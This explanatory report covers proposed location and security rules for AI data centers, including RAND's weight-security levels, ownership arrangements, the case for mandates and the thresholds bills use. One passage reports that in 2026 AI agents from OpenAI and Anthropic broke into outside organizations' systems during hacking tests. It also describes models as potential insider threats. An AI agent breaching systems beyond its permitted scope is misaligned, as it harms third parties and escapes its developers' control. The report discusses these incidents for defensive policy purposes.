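# Government Location and Security Rules for Data Centers That Host Advanced AI

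## What an AI data center is and who controls each part of it

An AI data center is a building or campus whose computers mainly train AI models or run them for users. Governments, think tanks and industry groups have proposed rules for where these data centers may be located, how their owners must secure them, who may use their computers and who certifies that they comply. Many of these rules have no legal force yet. NIST, the US agency that writes technical standards, scheduled a workshop on AI data center security standards for July 2026.

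### Training, inference and model weights

A developer trains a model by using computers to pass enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights. Inference is when the trained model answers requests. It typically draws less power than training but happens far more often, according to the glossary of *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI data centers.

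Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. An ordinary data center can hold unrelated servers, but the servers in an AI data center have to work together as a single machine, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. The cables and switches that connect the servers are part of that machine, so whoever controls them can disrupt the work.

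Most of the proposed security rules aim to stop someone from copying the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organization RAND, explains that a thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for about every 750 words. Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centers and weights, that the thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

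Their size makes frontier model weights somewhat easier to protect. They run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, notes that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as people can with an idea. But the weights are rarely in only one place. Inference needs a copy in the memory of the accelerators that run the model, so a model that serves users from ten sites has copies at all ten. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops too, and rules about buildings would not protect those copies. Guarding particular copies of an open-weight model is pointless, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

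### Why megawatts

A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Floor space is a poor guide because a single rack of AI servers can draw 30 to 50 kilowatts. Chip counts are also a poor guide because they give old chips the same weight as much faster new ones.

IFP, an American think tank, reported in early 2025 that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs that drew around 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American households use. That is 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, including supporting equipment. Hyperscale data centers, the largest class, average more than 40 megawatts of capacity, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly planned a single supercomputer of up to 5 gigawatts, or 5,000 megawatts, for as early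 as 2028.

Megawatts are also useful as a measure because outsiders can learn the figure. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), a site's power demand determines whether it connects to the local distribution network or directly to the high-voltage transmission system. The utility therefore has to know the demand before it can plan the connection. AI data centers also tend to use the power they request. IFP put the yearly cost of electricity at about a twentieth of the yearly cost of the hardware, so owners have a strong incentive to keep the chips busy around the clock. However, power demand doesn't show what kind of work a site does, since a 40-megawatt site may train a frontier model or store photographs.

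IFP expects developers to build training sites wherever they can get enough power, and inference sites closer to the users they serve.

### Four arrangements of ownership and control

The company that trains a model often does not own the data center building, and sometimes does not own the computers either. Most cases fit one of four ownership arrangements.

In the first arrangement, a company occupies its own building and is responsible for everything from the fence to the software. The very large technology firms that build this way are called hyperscalers.

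A company may instead lease a whole building, which then holds no other firm's servers. The lease sets out what the landlord and tenant each do. Some landlords provide little more than a shell with a power supply, and the tenant fits out and runs the rest. Others run the cooling plant and generators and employ the guards. Buildings that look identical from the outside can therefore have different kinds of operator.

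In a colocation data center, several tenants share one building. The operator rents out space, power and cooling, and each tenant installs its own servers, usually in a locked cage or room. A contract called a service-level agreement sets how reliably the operator must deliver what the tenant pays for. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) calls these agreements both a selling point and a financial risk for the operator.

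The fourth arrangement adds a cloud firm to the chain. It rents colocation space, fills it with accelerators and resells the computing, often by the GPU-hour (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The customer doesn't need to visit the building. How much of the software the customer controls depends on the product. A Cisco sales brief (2026) distinguishes "neoclouds", which specialize in AI, from general-purpose clouds. Neoclouds rent out bare-metal servers, so the customer gets the whole machine and can choose even its operating system. General-purpose clouds mostly rent out virtual machines, which are portions of a server that the cloud firm's software keeps separate.

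| Arrangement | Door | Power and cooling | Network | Servers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in its own building | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Whole building leased to one company | Tenant or landlord, by lease | Tenant or landlord, by lease | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Colocation | Operator for the building, each tenant for its own cage | Operator | Operator for shared cabling, each tenant inside its own space | Each tenant | Each tenant |
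| Cloud firm in colocation space | Operator for the building, cloud firm for its cage | Operator | Operator for shared cabling, cloud firm inside its own space | Cloud firm | Cloud firm and its customer, split by product |

Contracts vary, and these arrangements can be combined. For example, an AI developer may rent computing from a hyperscaler that owns its building. The first row then describes the hyperscaler, and the developer controls only its own software.

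The top row is the easiest to write rules for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a survey of gaps in existing security standards, covers only sites with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models. That leaves out a large part of the industry. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and water supply, puts colocation at about 48 percent of US data center energy use in 2024 and hyperscalers at 36 to 40 percent. These shares cover every kind of data center, so they do not show how much AI work takes place in shared buildings. According to *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers*, large models are trained in hyperscale facilities, while inference is pushing businesses toward colocation. Most of those businesses are not frontier developers, but a frontier developer that serves users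 from colocation space puts its weights in a building where another company controls entry. The difficulties of enforcing rules in shared buildings start with that split in control.

### RAND's five security levels

A rule for protecting model weights has to specify how much protection is enough. Many proposals take their standard from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale.

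RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined each security level as the protection a system needs against the matching class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the original figures. The right-hand column below gives an example from the 2024 benchmarks for the building itself.

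| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Example for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | An ordinary cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access | Regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
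| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | A ban on personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Supervision of everyone who enters |

The attackers' maximum budget grows a millionfold from SL1, the lowest level, to SL5, the highest. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them, so even SL5 does not guarantee protection.

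To set the measures for each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each defense in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it protects against. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The benchmarks also include two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

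A level describes the whole system. RAND stresses that money spent against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one open route. The SL2 benchmark includes both guards at the data center and encryption of the weights whenever they travel over a network. In colocation, the operator hires the guards and the tenant encrypts the weights, so neither can bring the system to SL2 alone.

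The scale also doesn't show how well companies protect their models now. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and companies do not publish which level they have reached. Outsiders' estimates differ. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. These estimates contradict each other if the firms starting on SL4 had already finished SL3. Neither source offers evidence that would settle the matter, so it is important to know who checked any claim that a company "is at SL3".

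RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* still treats it as a goal that needs a national effort. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues more narrowly that proven technology is enough to build very secure sites for inference today, if users accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft from outside RAND, has begun to turn SL5 into written requirements.

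Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename the original levels, SL1 to SL5, as WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, because they add a parallel scale for protecting research ideas. Most other writers still use SL for the weight levels.

### Mandates, conditions and zoning

A mandate is a legal duty that applies whether or not a company wants anything from the government. A condition is a requirement that a company accepts in return for something, such as land, a permit, money, chips or a contract.

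*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, proposes making AI data centers the seventeenth sector of critical infrastructure under CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and setting federal baselines for their physical and digital security. If Congress made those baselines binding, the operator of a covered facility would have to meet them even if it used its own land and money. Nuclear, chemical and health care companies already face enforced security standards, which RAND has studied as models for AI.

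IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", in which the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if the companies committed to stronger security. A company that found its own power and waited for its own permits would not have to make this commitment. IFP argues that developers are racing one another, so a firm that pays for strong security on its own falls behind, and that faster access to power would make up for the cost.

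The government can impose the same duty by mandate or by contract. IAPS, for example, wants AI data centers to report security breaches to the government. It suggests covering them in a federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure, still pending when IAPS wrote, which would make reporting mandatory. The other option it suggests is writing the duty into federal purchasing contracts, which would bind only the companies that sell to the government.

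Zoning is the power of a local government, usually a city or county, to decide what owners may build on their land and how they may use it. A data center on private land normally needs zoning that allows it. Local governments have limited control over federal land, which is one reason IFP looked there for places to build quickly.

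## The argument for compulsory security rules, premise by premise

A mandate needs more justification than a condition, because a company cannot decline it. The case for one rests on four premises:

1. Theft or sabotage at some AI data centers would harm people outside the company.
2. Present protection does not stop the attackers who matter, above all the intelligence agencies and hacking groups of capable states.
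3. Companies will not close the gap alone, because whoever spends time and money on security falls behind its rivals.
4. Rules on the facility would close the gap at an acceptable cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If companies would fix their security anyway, a mandate is unnecessary, and if facility rules don't stop attacks, a mandate costs money without protecting anyone.

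### Premise 1: theft or sabotage would harm outsiders

The best-documented harm so far comes from physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists several large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing app Careem among the businesses that reported disruptions. Those banks' customers had no say in how Amazon protected its buildings. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The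 Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that customers were losing data permanently.

The disruption stayed local, however. AP contrasted it with earlier Amazon software failures that spread around the world. Halverson recalled in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that one Amazon outage in October 2025 affected much of the internet for about 15 hours.

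These sites provided general cloud services, and none of the news reports says they held a frontier model's weights. But people can depend on an AI data center in the same way. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 government uses of AI in which the output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. The think tank also warns that attackers who control a large site's workload could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, enough to disturb the grid that serves its neighbors.

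Theft harms outsiders differently, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safety training. How much harm this does depends on what the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models (ones whose developers keep the weights to themselves) from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

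One objection is that stolen weights lose their value quickly. The research organization Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that continues, a thief who steals a frontier model today gains about four months over someone who waits for an open-weight model of equal ability. An expensive security program might not be worth its price if it protects a four-month lead.

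The true gap may be longer than four months. The same comparison puts it at 8 points on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A later finding on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some outside hosts run open models badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are and could overstate the gap.

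A few months can also matter a lot. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If someone steals the model in its first week, attackers and defenders start at the same time. A thief may also steal more than once. IAPS notes that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. A group with that kind of access to a developer could take each new model as it appears and never fall four months behind. The objection doesn't apply to sabotage, because a destroyed site can't serve its customers whether or not a free model exists.

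The objection does limit what a rule should protect. Once an open-weight model can do everything an older closed model can, there is little point in guarding the older one against theft. A duty to protect weights could therefore expire model by model, and many data centers that run only older models would never need the strictest protection. A duty to keep a site running would instead depend on who relies on the site.

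### Premise 2: present protection does not stop capable states

The evidence here is mostly expert judgment. IAPS interviewed or took comments from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that AI data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It pointed to weaknesses in three areas: signals that chips give off as they work, parts tampered with before delivery, and model weights being taken out undetected. It was most worried about weaknesses that several suppliers share responsibility for, since each can assume that another has dealt with them.

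Readers can check IAPS's reasoning against published research on these kinds of attack, but hardly any measurements of real sites are available to test its conclusion. IAPS says independent researchers struggle to study how much the hardware leaks partly because chip makers keep their designs private.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes more alarming claims that are harder to check. Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers at AI companies, data center builders and former intelligence officers. In November 2024, they and a group of former special forces operators toured a data center that housed AI clusters. One of these operators estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and Harris and Harris put the cost of disabling a $2 billion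 facility at $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security lead thought repairs would take six months to a year.

Harris and Harris redacted the method and the component, and left most of their interviewees unnamed. That is sensible for a report on unfixed weaknesses, but it prevents outsiders from testing the estimate. The estimate also covers only one building, and the people who made it did not carry out the attack. Another operator said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, which suggests that part of the security gap comes from neglect.

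Their broader claims have even less public evidence. They write that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer, and that insiders told them state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The passage about the thefts gives no model, date or company. They were also planning a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so they were looking for whatever could make the project fail.

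Other writers have since repeated these findings. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites the cheap attack and the Chinese-made parts as grounds for putting the riskiest models in data centers that the government audits. His essay reuses the evidence without strengthening it. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the think tank New America, draws on more than 100 sources and five expert interviews. She sorts the threats into six layers, from hardware to geopolitics, and her examples are mostly attacks on ordinary data centers and their suppliers. The security firm Lava Labs likewise found that ordinary and AI data centers face largely similar risks, according to SecurityWeek, although AI makes the damage spread further. If that is right, ordinary good security practice would close much of the gap.

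| Report | Evidence | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Interviews and comments from 21 experts | A security standard, funded research, incident reporting, fewer Chinese parts |
| Harris and Harris | More than 100 interviews and a site tour, partly redacted | Stricter and more consistent requirements, prototypes that former special operators try to break |
| Lee | Five interviews and over 100 sources | Incentives for operators who meet security requirements |
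| American Security Project | Mostly published sources, some interviews | Critical infrastructure status and federal baselines |

None of these reports documents a particular theft of frontier weights from a data center. The usual reply to this objection is that victims have no duty to report. IAPS gives the example of OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. American Security Project says that companies rarely disclose physical intrusions either. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't suggest that thefts have happened. A reporting duty would help to establish whether they have, and it would cost far less than rebuilding data centers.

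The premise is best supported for attacks by the most capable states. No one could meet SL5 when RAND defined it, and no later report in this debate claims that a company has done so. It is much less certain how far an average site falls short against criminals or less capable states.

### Premise 3: companies will not close the gap alone

Companies could spend too little on security for two reasons. IAPS stresses that part of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and national security rather than on the company itself. IFP stresses the race between developers and calls the result a market failure, meaning that each firm acts sensibly for itself but the public is worse off.

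Suppose a security measure costs a developer $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. A theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $2 billion. The measure is worth $25 million a year to the developer (5 percent of $500 million), which is less than it costs, so the developer declines to adopt it. Counting everyone's losses, the measure is worth $125 million a year (5 percent of $2.5 billion), well above its cost.

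Suppose instead that a theft would cost the developer itself $2 billion. The measure is then worth $100 million to the developer, which should be willing to pay $50 million for it. But if installing it also delays the next model by a month, and a rival that skips the measure takes $80 million of business in that month, the total cost rises to $130 million and the developer declines again. If every rival had to install the same measure, none would gain from the delay and each would be better off with the measure than without it. A mandate can therefore give companies a level of security that they want but that would lose them money if they adopted it alone. Developers the mandate doesn't cover, such as those in another country, would still gain from the delay.

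There is little public evidence that the race has this effect. IFP infers the effect from firms' incentives and does not compare what firms spend on security with what they should spend. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders knew their security was poor and accepted this because better security would mean losing the lead, but he said this was only his guess.

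There is also evidence that companies act without being forced, such as the industry task force on SL5. Harris and Harris acknowledge that after their first report in 2024, most American frontier developers improved their security somewhat. Arnold opposes the light-touch view that heavy regulation is unnecessary because AI companies already want to keep their work out of Chinese hands and avoid disasters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a middle course in which developers would have to publish their safety tests and plans. Arnold replies that disclosure cannot stop a foreign intelligence service, and that a commercial company cannot be expected to hold one off by itself. His reply shows that holding off an intelligence service is hard, but not that a legal duty would make a company better at it.

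Customers and insurers could in principle push companies further. Harris and Harris found that data center security requirements usually come from contracts with customers, not from a common set of best practices. But customers mainly notice when a service stops. Lee reports that a five-hour failure in 2021 cost Amazon $34 million in revenue, which gives operators a reason to prevent outages. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original running, so customers may never find out. Insurance has a similar gap, because insurers price the losses that a policyholder could claim for or have to pay, and these seldom include harm to national security.

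Market pressure also depends on an agreed way to recognize strong security, because insurers cannot offer a discount for it otherwise. IAPS expects a common standard to help, because companies could use it to prove their level of security to investors, insurers and customers. This is a reason to write a standard, even a voluntary one. The case for compulsion would become much stronger only if insurers and large buyers then ignored the standard.

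Even a willing company may not know how to stop a foreign intelligence agency. IFP says that the main problems are expertise and cost, and that companies need help from American intelligence agencies. A mandate would not supply that expertise, so the government would also have to share what it knows about attackers, perhaps with companies whose staff have no security clearance.

This partly explains why writers who accept the market failure recommend different remedies. Lee and IFP, which proposes Special Compute Zones, prefer incentives. American Security Project wants federal baselines, and Arnold wants binding rules for high-risk models. The market failure justifies some government action, but the case for compulsion also depends on the claim that too many important sites would turn down a voluntary deal. Nobody has yet shown how many would.

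### Premise 4: facility rules would work at an acceptable cost

A rule can be justified in theory and still miss the attacks that happen. Several recorded incidents give a rough test.

The Gulf strikes are the clearest case of physical damage. AP observed that the guards, fences and cameras at Amazon's sites are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles. A rule requiring spare capacity in a distant region could have shortened the outages, because Amazon's zones within one region lie within 100 kilometers of each other and two of them failed together. But every backup site that is ready to run a frontier model holds another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

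Further strikes may have followed. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iranian forces said they had hit the site with cruise missiles. The claim came through Iranian state-linked media, so, unlike the March strikes, it should not count as a confirmed attack.

Building rules are better suited to preventing smaller physical attacks. According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers. A wider perimeter or a wall around the generators could stop such attacks. The former special forces operators on the Gladstone tour also worried about exposed equipment, which takes months to replace and costs little to protect.

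The AI agent incidents of 2026 resulted from failures in software and test design, not from anyone entering a building or stealing weights. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests with faulty settings. The agents were already running on their developers' computers with the developers' permission.

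Thiergart has argued that developers should treat AI models inside a data center as a new type of insider threat. On that view, a facility rule could help if it covered network security as well as physical access. RAND's design for highly secure inference sites includes data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. Such strict barriers could have kept an agent from reaching the open internet, but only if the developer had run its tests inside such a site. A rule that covered only the buildings where companies train or serve finished models would not apply if a developer ran the same test elsewhere.

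| Incident | Where protection failed | What a facility rule could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes on Amazon sites, March 2026 | Structures, power and two zones at once | Little at the site; distant spare capacity could shorten outages |
| Homemade explosives at data centers | Equipment outside the building | Perimeter and shielding could stop them |
| Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese firms | An employee with real access | Little at the door; vetting and monitoring might help |
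| OpenAI breach of 2023 | OpenAI kept it from the authorities | A reporting duty could have alerted the government |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents, 2026 | Software and test settings | Limits on outgoing connections, if the test ran inside a covered facility |

The Google case, which Harris and Harris cite, involved trade secrets, not model weights. Such secrets are harder to protect because, as Thiergart points out, a valuable research idea can be just a few lines of code. The table is also a biased sample because it includes only incidents that became public, and a successful theft of weights by a careful state would probably not be among them. Still, a rule covering only walls and guards would have prevented just one of the five incidents. A broader rule covering networks, staff and reporting would have prevented more, but much of it would apply to the companies that use the building rather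 than to its owner.

#### What the rules would cost

The American Security Project, which gives the most prominent figure, estimates that by 2030 the United States needs at least $500 billion more in AI computing than currently projected, and at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defenses. The $500 billion would mainly buy spare capacity, so that other sites could take over if one failed. Only the $2 billion, or 0.4 percent of the larger sum, is for security itself.

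Both numbers are poorly supported. For the first, the think tank cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Bain on how to meet demand for computing, and for the second, a guide to data center construction prices from the property adviser Encor Advisors. It does not show how it derived either number from its source. A guide to ordinary construction prices is a poor basis for estimating what it would cost to stop a foreign intelligence service, and $2 billion for the whole country is only as much as the value of the single facility that Harris and Harris describe. That sum could plausibly pay for walls, cameras and better monitoring at many sites, but nothing in the estimate suggests that it would bring them to SL5.

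Requiring SL5 everywhere would do far more harm by limiting what data centers can be used for than by raising spending on construction and guards. RAND recommends its secure inference sites for national security and emergency response, because their operating limits make them unsuitable for most other uses. An ordinary AI service that changes its software every week, for example, could not run on a site with fixed software.

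#### Slower building, building abroad and paperwork

Critics worry that new rules would slow construction, which power shortages already delay. The American Security Project reports that an estimated 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and it calls limited power the biggest constraint. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, blames permitting delays and the risk of lawsuits, and cites a transmission line that took a decade to approve. While a project waits for power, its designers have time to include security features, which IAPS notes is simpler and cheaper than rebuilding later. A rule for new sites should therefore cause less delay than one that requires changes to finished buildings.

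Rules about parts are an exception. The United States depends on China for some data center parts, and Harris and Harris found that many critical parts already had waiting lists of several years. They want the United States to make as many of these parts as possible but expect the shift to take years. An immediate ban on Chinese parts would stop a lot of construction, while a gradual ban would leave the weakness in data centers built in the meantime.

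Strict rules at home could also send companies abroad. Gulf states attract AI companies with cheap energy and government money, and both IAPS and IFP expect data centers outside the United States or its allies to be easier targets. A rule that moved a frontier developer there could leave its weights less safe. The 2026 strikes have made the Gulf less attractive, at least for now. An IT professor told AP that organizations using any cloud provider in the Middle East should shift their computing elsewhere. The American government also keeps some control over companies that move, because they need its permission to export advanced chips to many countries. IAPS suggests using export licenses to discourage the use of Chinese parts, and it expects a security standard to help governments set export requirements.

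The last worry is that companies will learn to pass inspections without becoming safer. Government systems already have strict security rules, and IAPS concedes that foreign attackers often breach even the high-security ones. Harris and Harris found that at many data centers, a visitor would have struggled to photograph the server halls but could easily have done other dangerous things, which are redacted in their report. Those sites would have scored full marks on a checklist about cameras. Harris and Harris want people who have carried out real sabotage operations to attack the design before construction begins and to keep testing it as the building goes up. A company can't meet this requirement with documents alone, but the government would have to find enough qualified attackers to test every site the rules cover.

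## Which facilities a rule would cover

Every rule about AI data centers needs a test for which sites it covers. A test that is too broad makes owners guard buildings that hold nothing valuable, while one that is too narrow misses sites that hold copies of a frontier model. Existing laws and proposals mostly use six tests, alone or in combination: a site's electric power, its chips, the share of the building used for AI work, the building's design, the capability of the models there, and whether someone has designated the site or model individually.

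### Six kinds of test

American bills usually define the data centers they cover by power demand. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, covers data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts. It applies whether or not the site does any AI work, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (S.4727) and its House companion, H.R. 9183, cover only sites above 50 megawatts that train or run AI at scale.

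Federal proposals and orders measure a data center's megawatts differently. S.4727 counts either the maximum rated capacity or the peak load, so it would cover a site built for 60 megawatts that draws only 20 in its first year. S.5054 refers only to "power demand", so the owner of that site could argue that it falls below the threshold. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order of July 2025, requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A 200-megawatt site that switched from storage to AI without drawing more power would not qualify.

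A chip test could count accelerators or add up their performance. The tax provision in S.5054 applies to buildings with at least one GPU, a very low threshold. Almost any AI data center meets it, but the bill defines a GPU partly by its ability to render images, so a building with only Google's TPUs might not. The closest thing to a performance test applies to models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

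The tax provision also requires that at least 20 percent of the building be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". King & Spalding note that the bill gives no method for calculating this share. Suppose a building has 100 AI racks that draw 40 kilowatts each and 900 ordinary racks that draw 8 kilowatts each. AI accounts for 10 percent of the racks but 36 percent of the power, so whether the building meets the requirement depends on the method.

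Some bills instead use a building's design to determine whether it is covered. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214, 2026), from Senator Sanders, covers sites that develop or run AI "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either use liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to one rack. An inspector can check power and cooling equipment without knowing what software the servers run.

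Warner's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), defines frontier models by capability. A model qualifies if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would develop the tests and revise them periodically. The bill's duties, such as giving the National Security Agency access before release, fall on the company that provides the model, not on the facility. A facility rule could still use this definition and cover every building that holds such a model's weights.

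Designation leaves the choice to a person or organization. The July 2025 order lets four cabinet secretaries designate projects for faster permits and financial support. But they can only choose among data center projects that already meet the 100-megawatt definition, so they could not add a 40-megawatt site even if it held valuable weights. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the "covered models" are frontier models that pass capability thresholds the developer sets. The developer knows its models best, but it also pays to protect them, which gives it a reason to set the thresholds high. That matters little in a voluntary standard, which a developer can ignore anyway, but in a mandate someone else would have to set or approve the thresholds.

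### Most thresholds serve energy policy

Most of the American thresholds concern electricity, water or permits, and few trigger security duties. They vary widely even for similar purposes. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), on how data centers get their electricity, applies from 20 megawatts. A proposed federal electricity tax reported by Techstrong IT would apply above 1 megawatt. H.R. 9340, on who pays for grid upgrades, sets its threshold at 100 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These thresholds may suit their own purposes, but a security rule that copied one would be using a figure chosen for its effect on the grid or the water supply.

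Britain and Singapore use a power threshold to decide which data centers have security duties. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, describes a bill that would cover sites with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt. Rated IT load is the power supplied to installed computers in normal operation, so it excludes cooling. The threshold is 10 megawatts for enterprise data centers, which serve only their owner's IT needs. Operators would have to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and report significant ones. The government was still amending the bill in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

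Singapore's parliament passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the bill requires a license for data centers above 10 megawatts of electrical capacity or S$100 million in average yearly revenue from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers meet at least one of these thresholds. The license rules cover physical security and recovery from fires, floods and power cuts.

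| Rule | What it covers | Purpose | Status | Security duties for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.5054, disclosure | 25 MW or more | Publish energy and water data | Bill | None |
| S.5054, tax | At least one GPU and 20% AI use | Limit a tax break | Bill | None |
| S.4214 | AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Pause construction | Bill | None |
| H.R. 9183 and S.4727 | AI sites over 50 MW | Environmental reports | Bills | None |
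| H.R. 9340 | Over 100 MW | Grid costs | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | None |
| July 2025 order | Over 100 MW of new AI load | Faster permits, finance and federal land | Executive order | No security standard |
| Special Compute Zones | Clusters of 5 GW or more | Power and permits in return for security | Think tank proposal | Yes, as a condition |
| S.5061 | Models with dangerous capabilities | Government testing before release | Bill | None; duties fall on the model's provider |
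| SL5 draft | Models chosen by the developer | Protection from the most capable states | Voluntary draft | Yes, if the developer adopts it |
| British bill | 1 MW of IT load, or 10 MW for enterprise sites | Security and continuity of service | Bill | Yes |
| Singapore's law | 10 MW or S$100 million in revenue | Security and continuity of service | Passed | Yes |

The British and Singaporean rules aim mainly to keep services running. The British paper's main example is a July 2022 heatwave in which two data centers failed, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. A data center's size is a reasonable guide to how much harm an outage would do, because a bigger site usually serves more people, but it is a much worse guide to where someone could steal a model.

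### What 25 megawatts finds and what it misses

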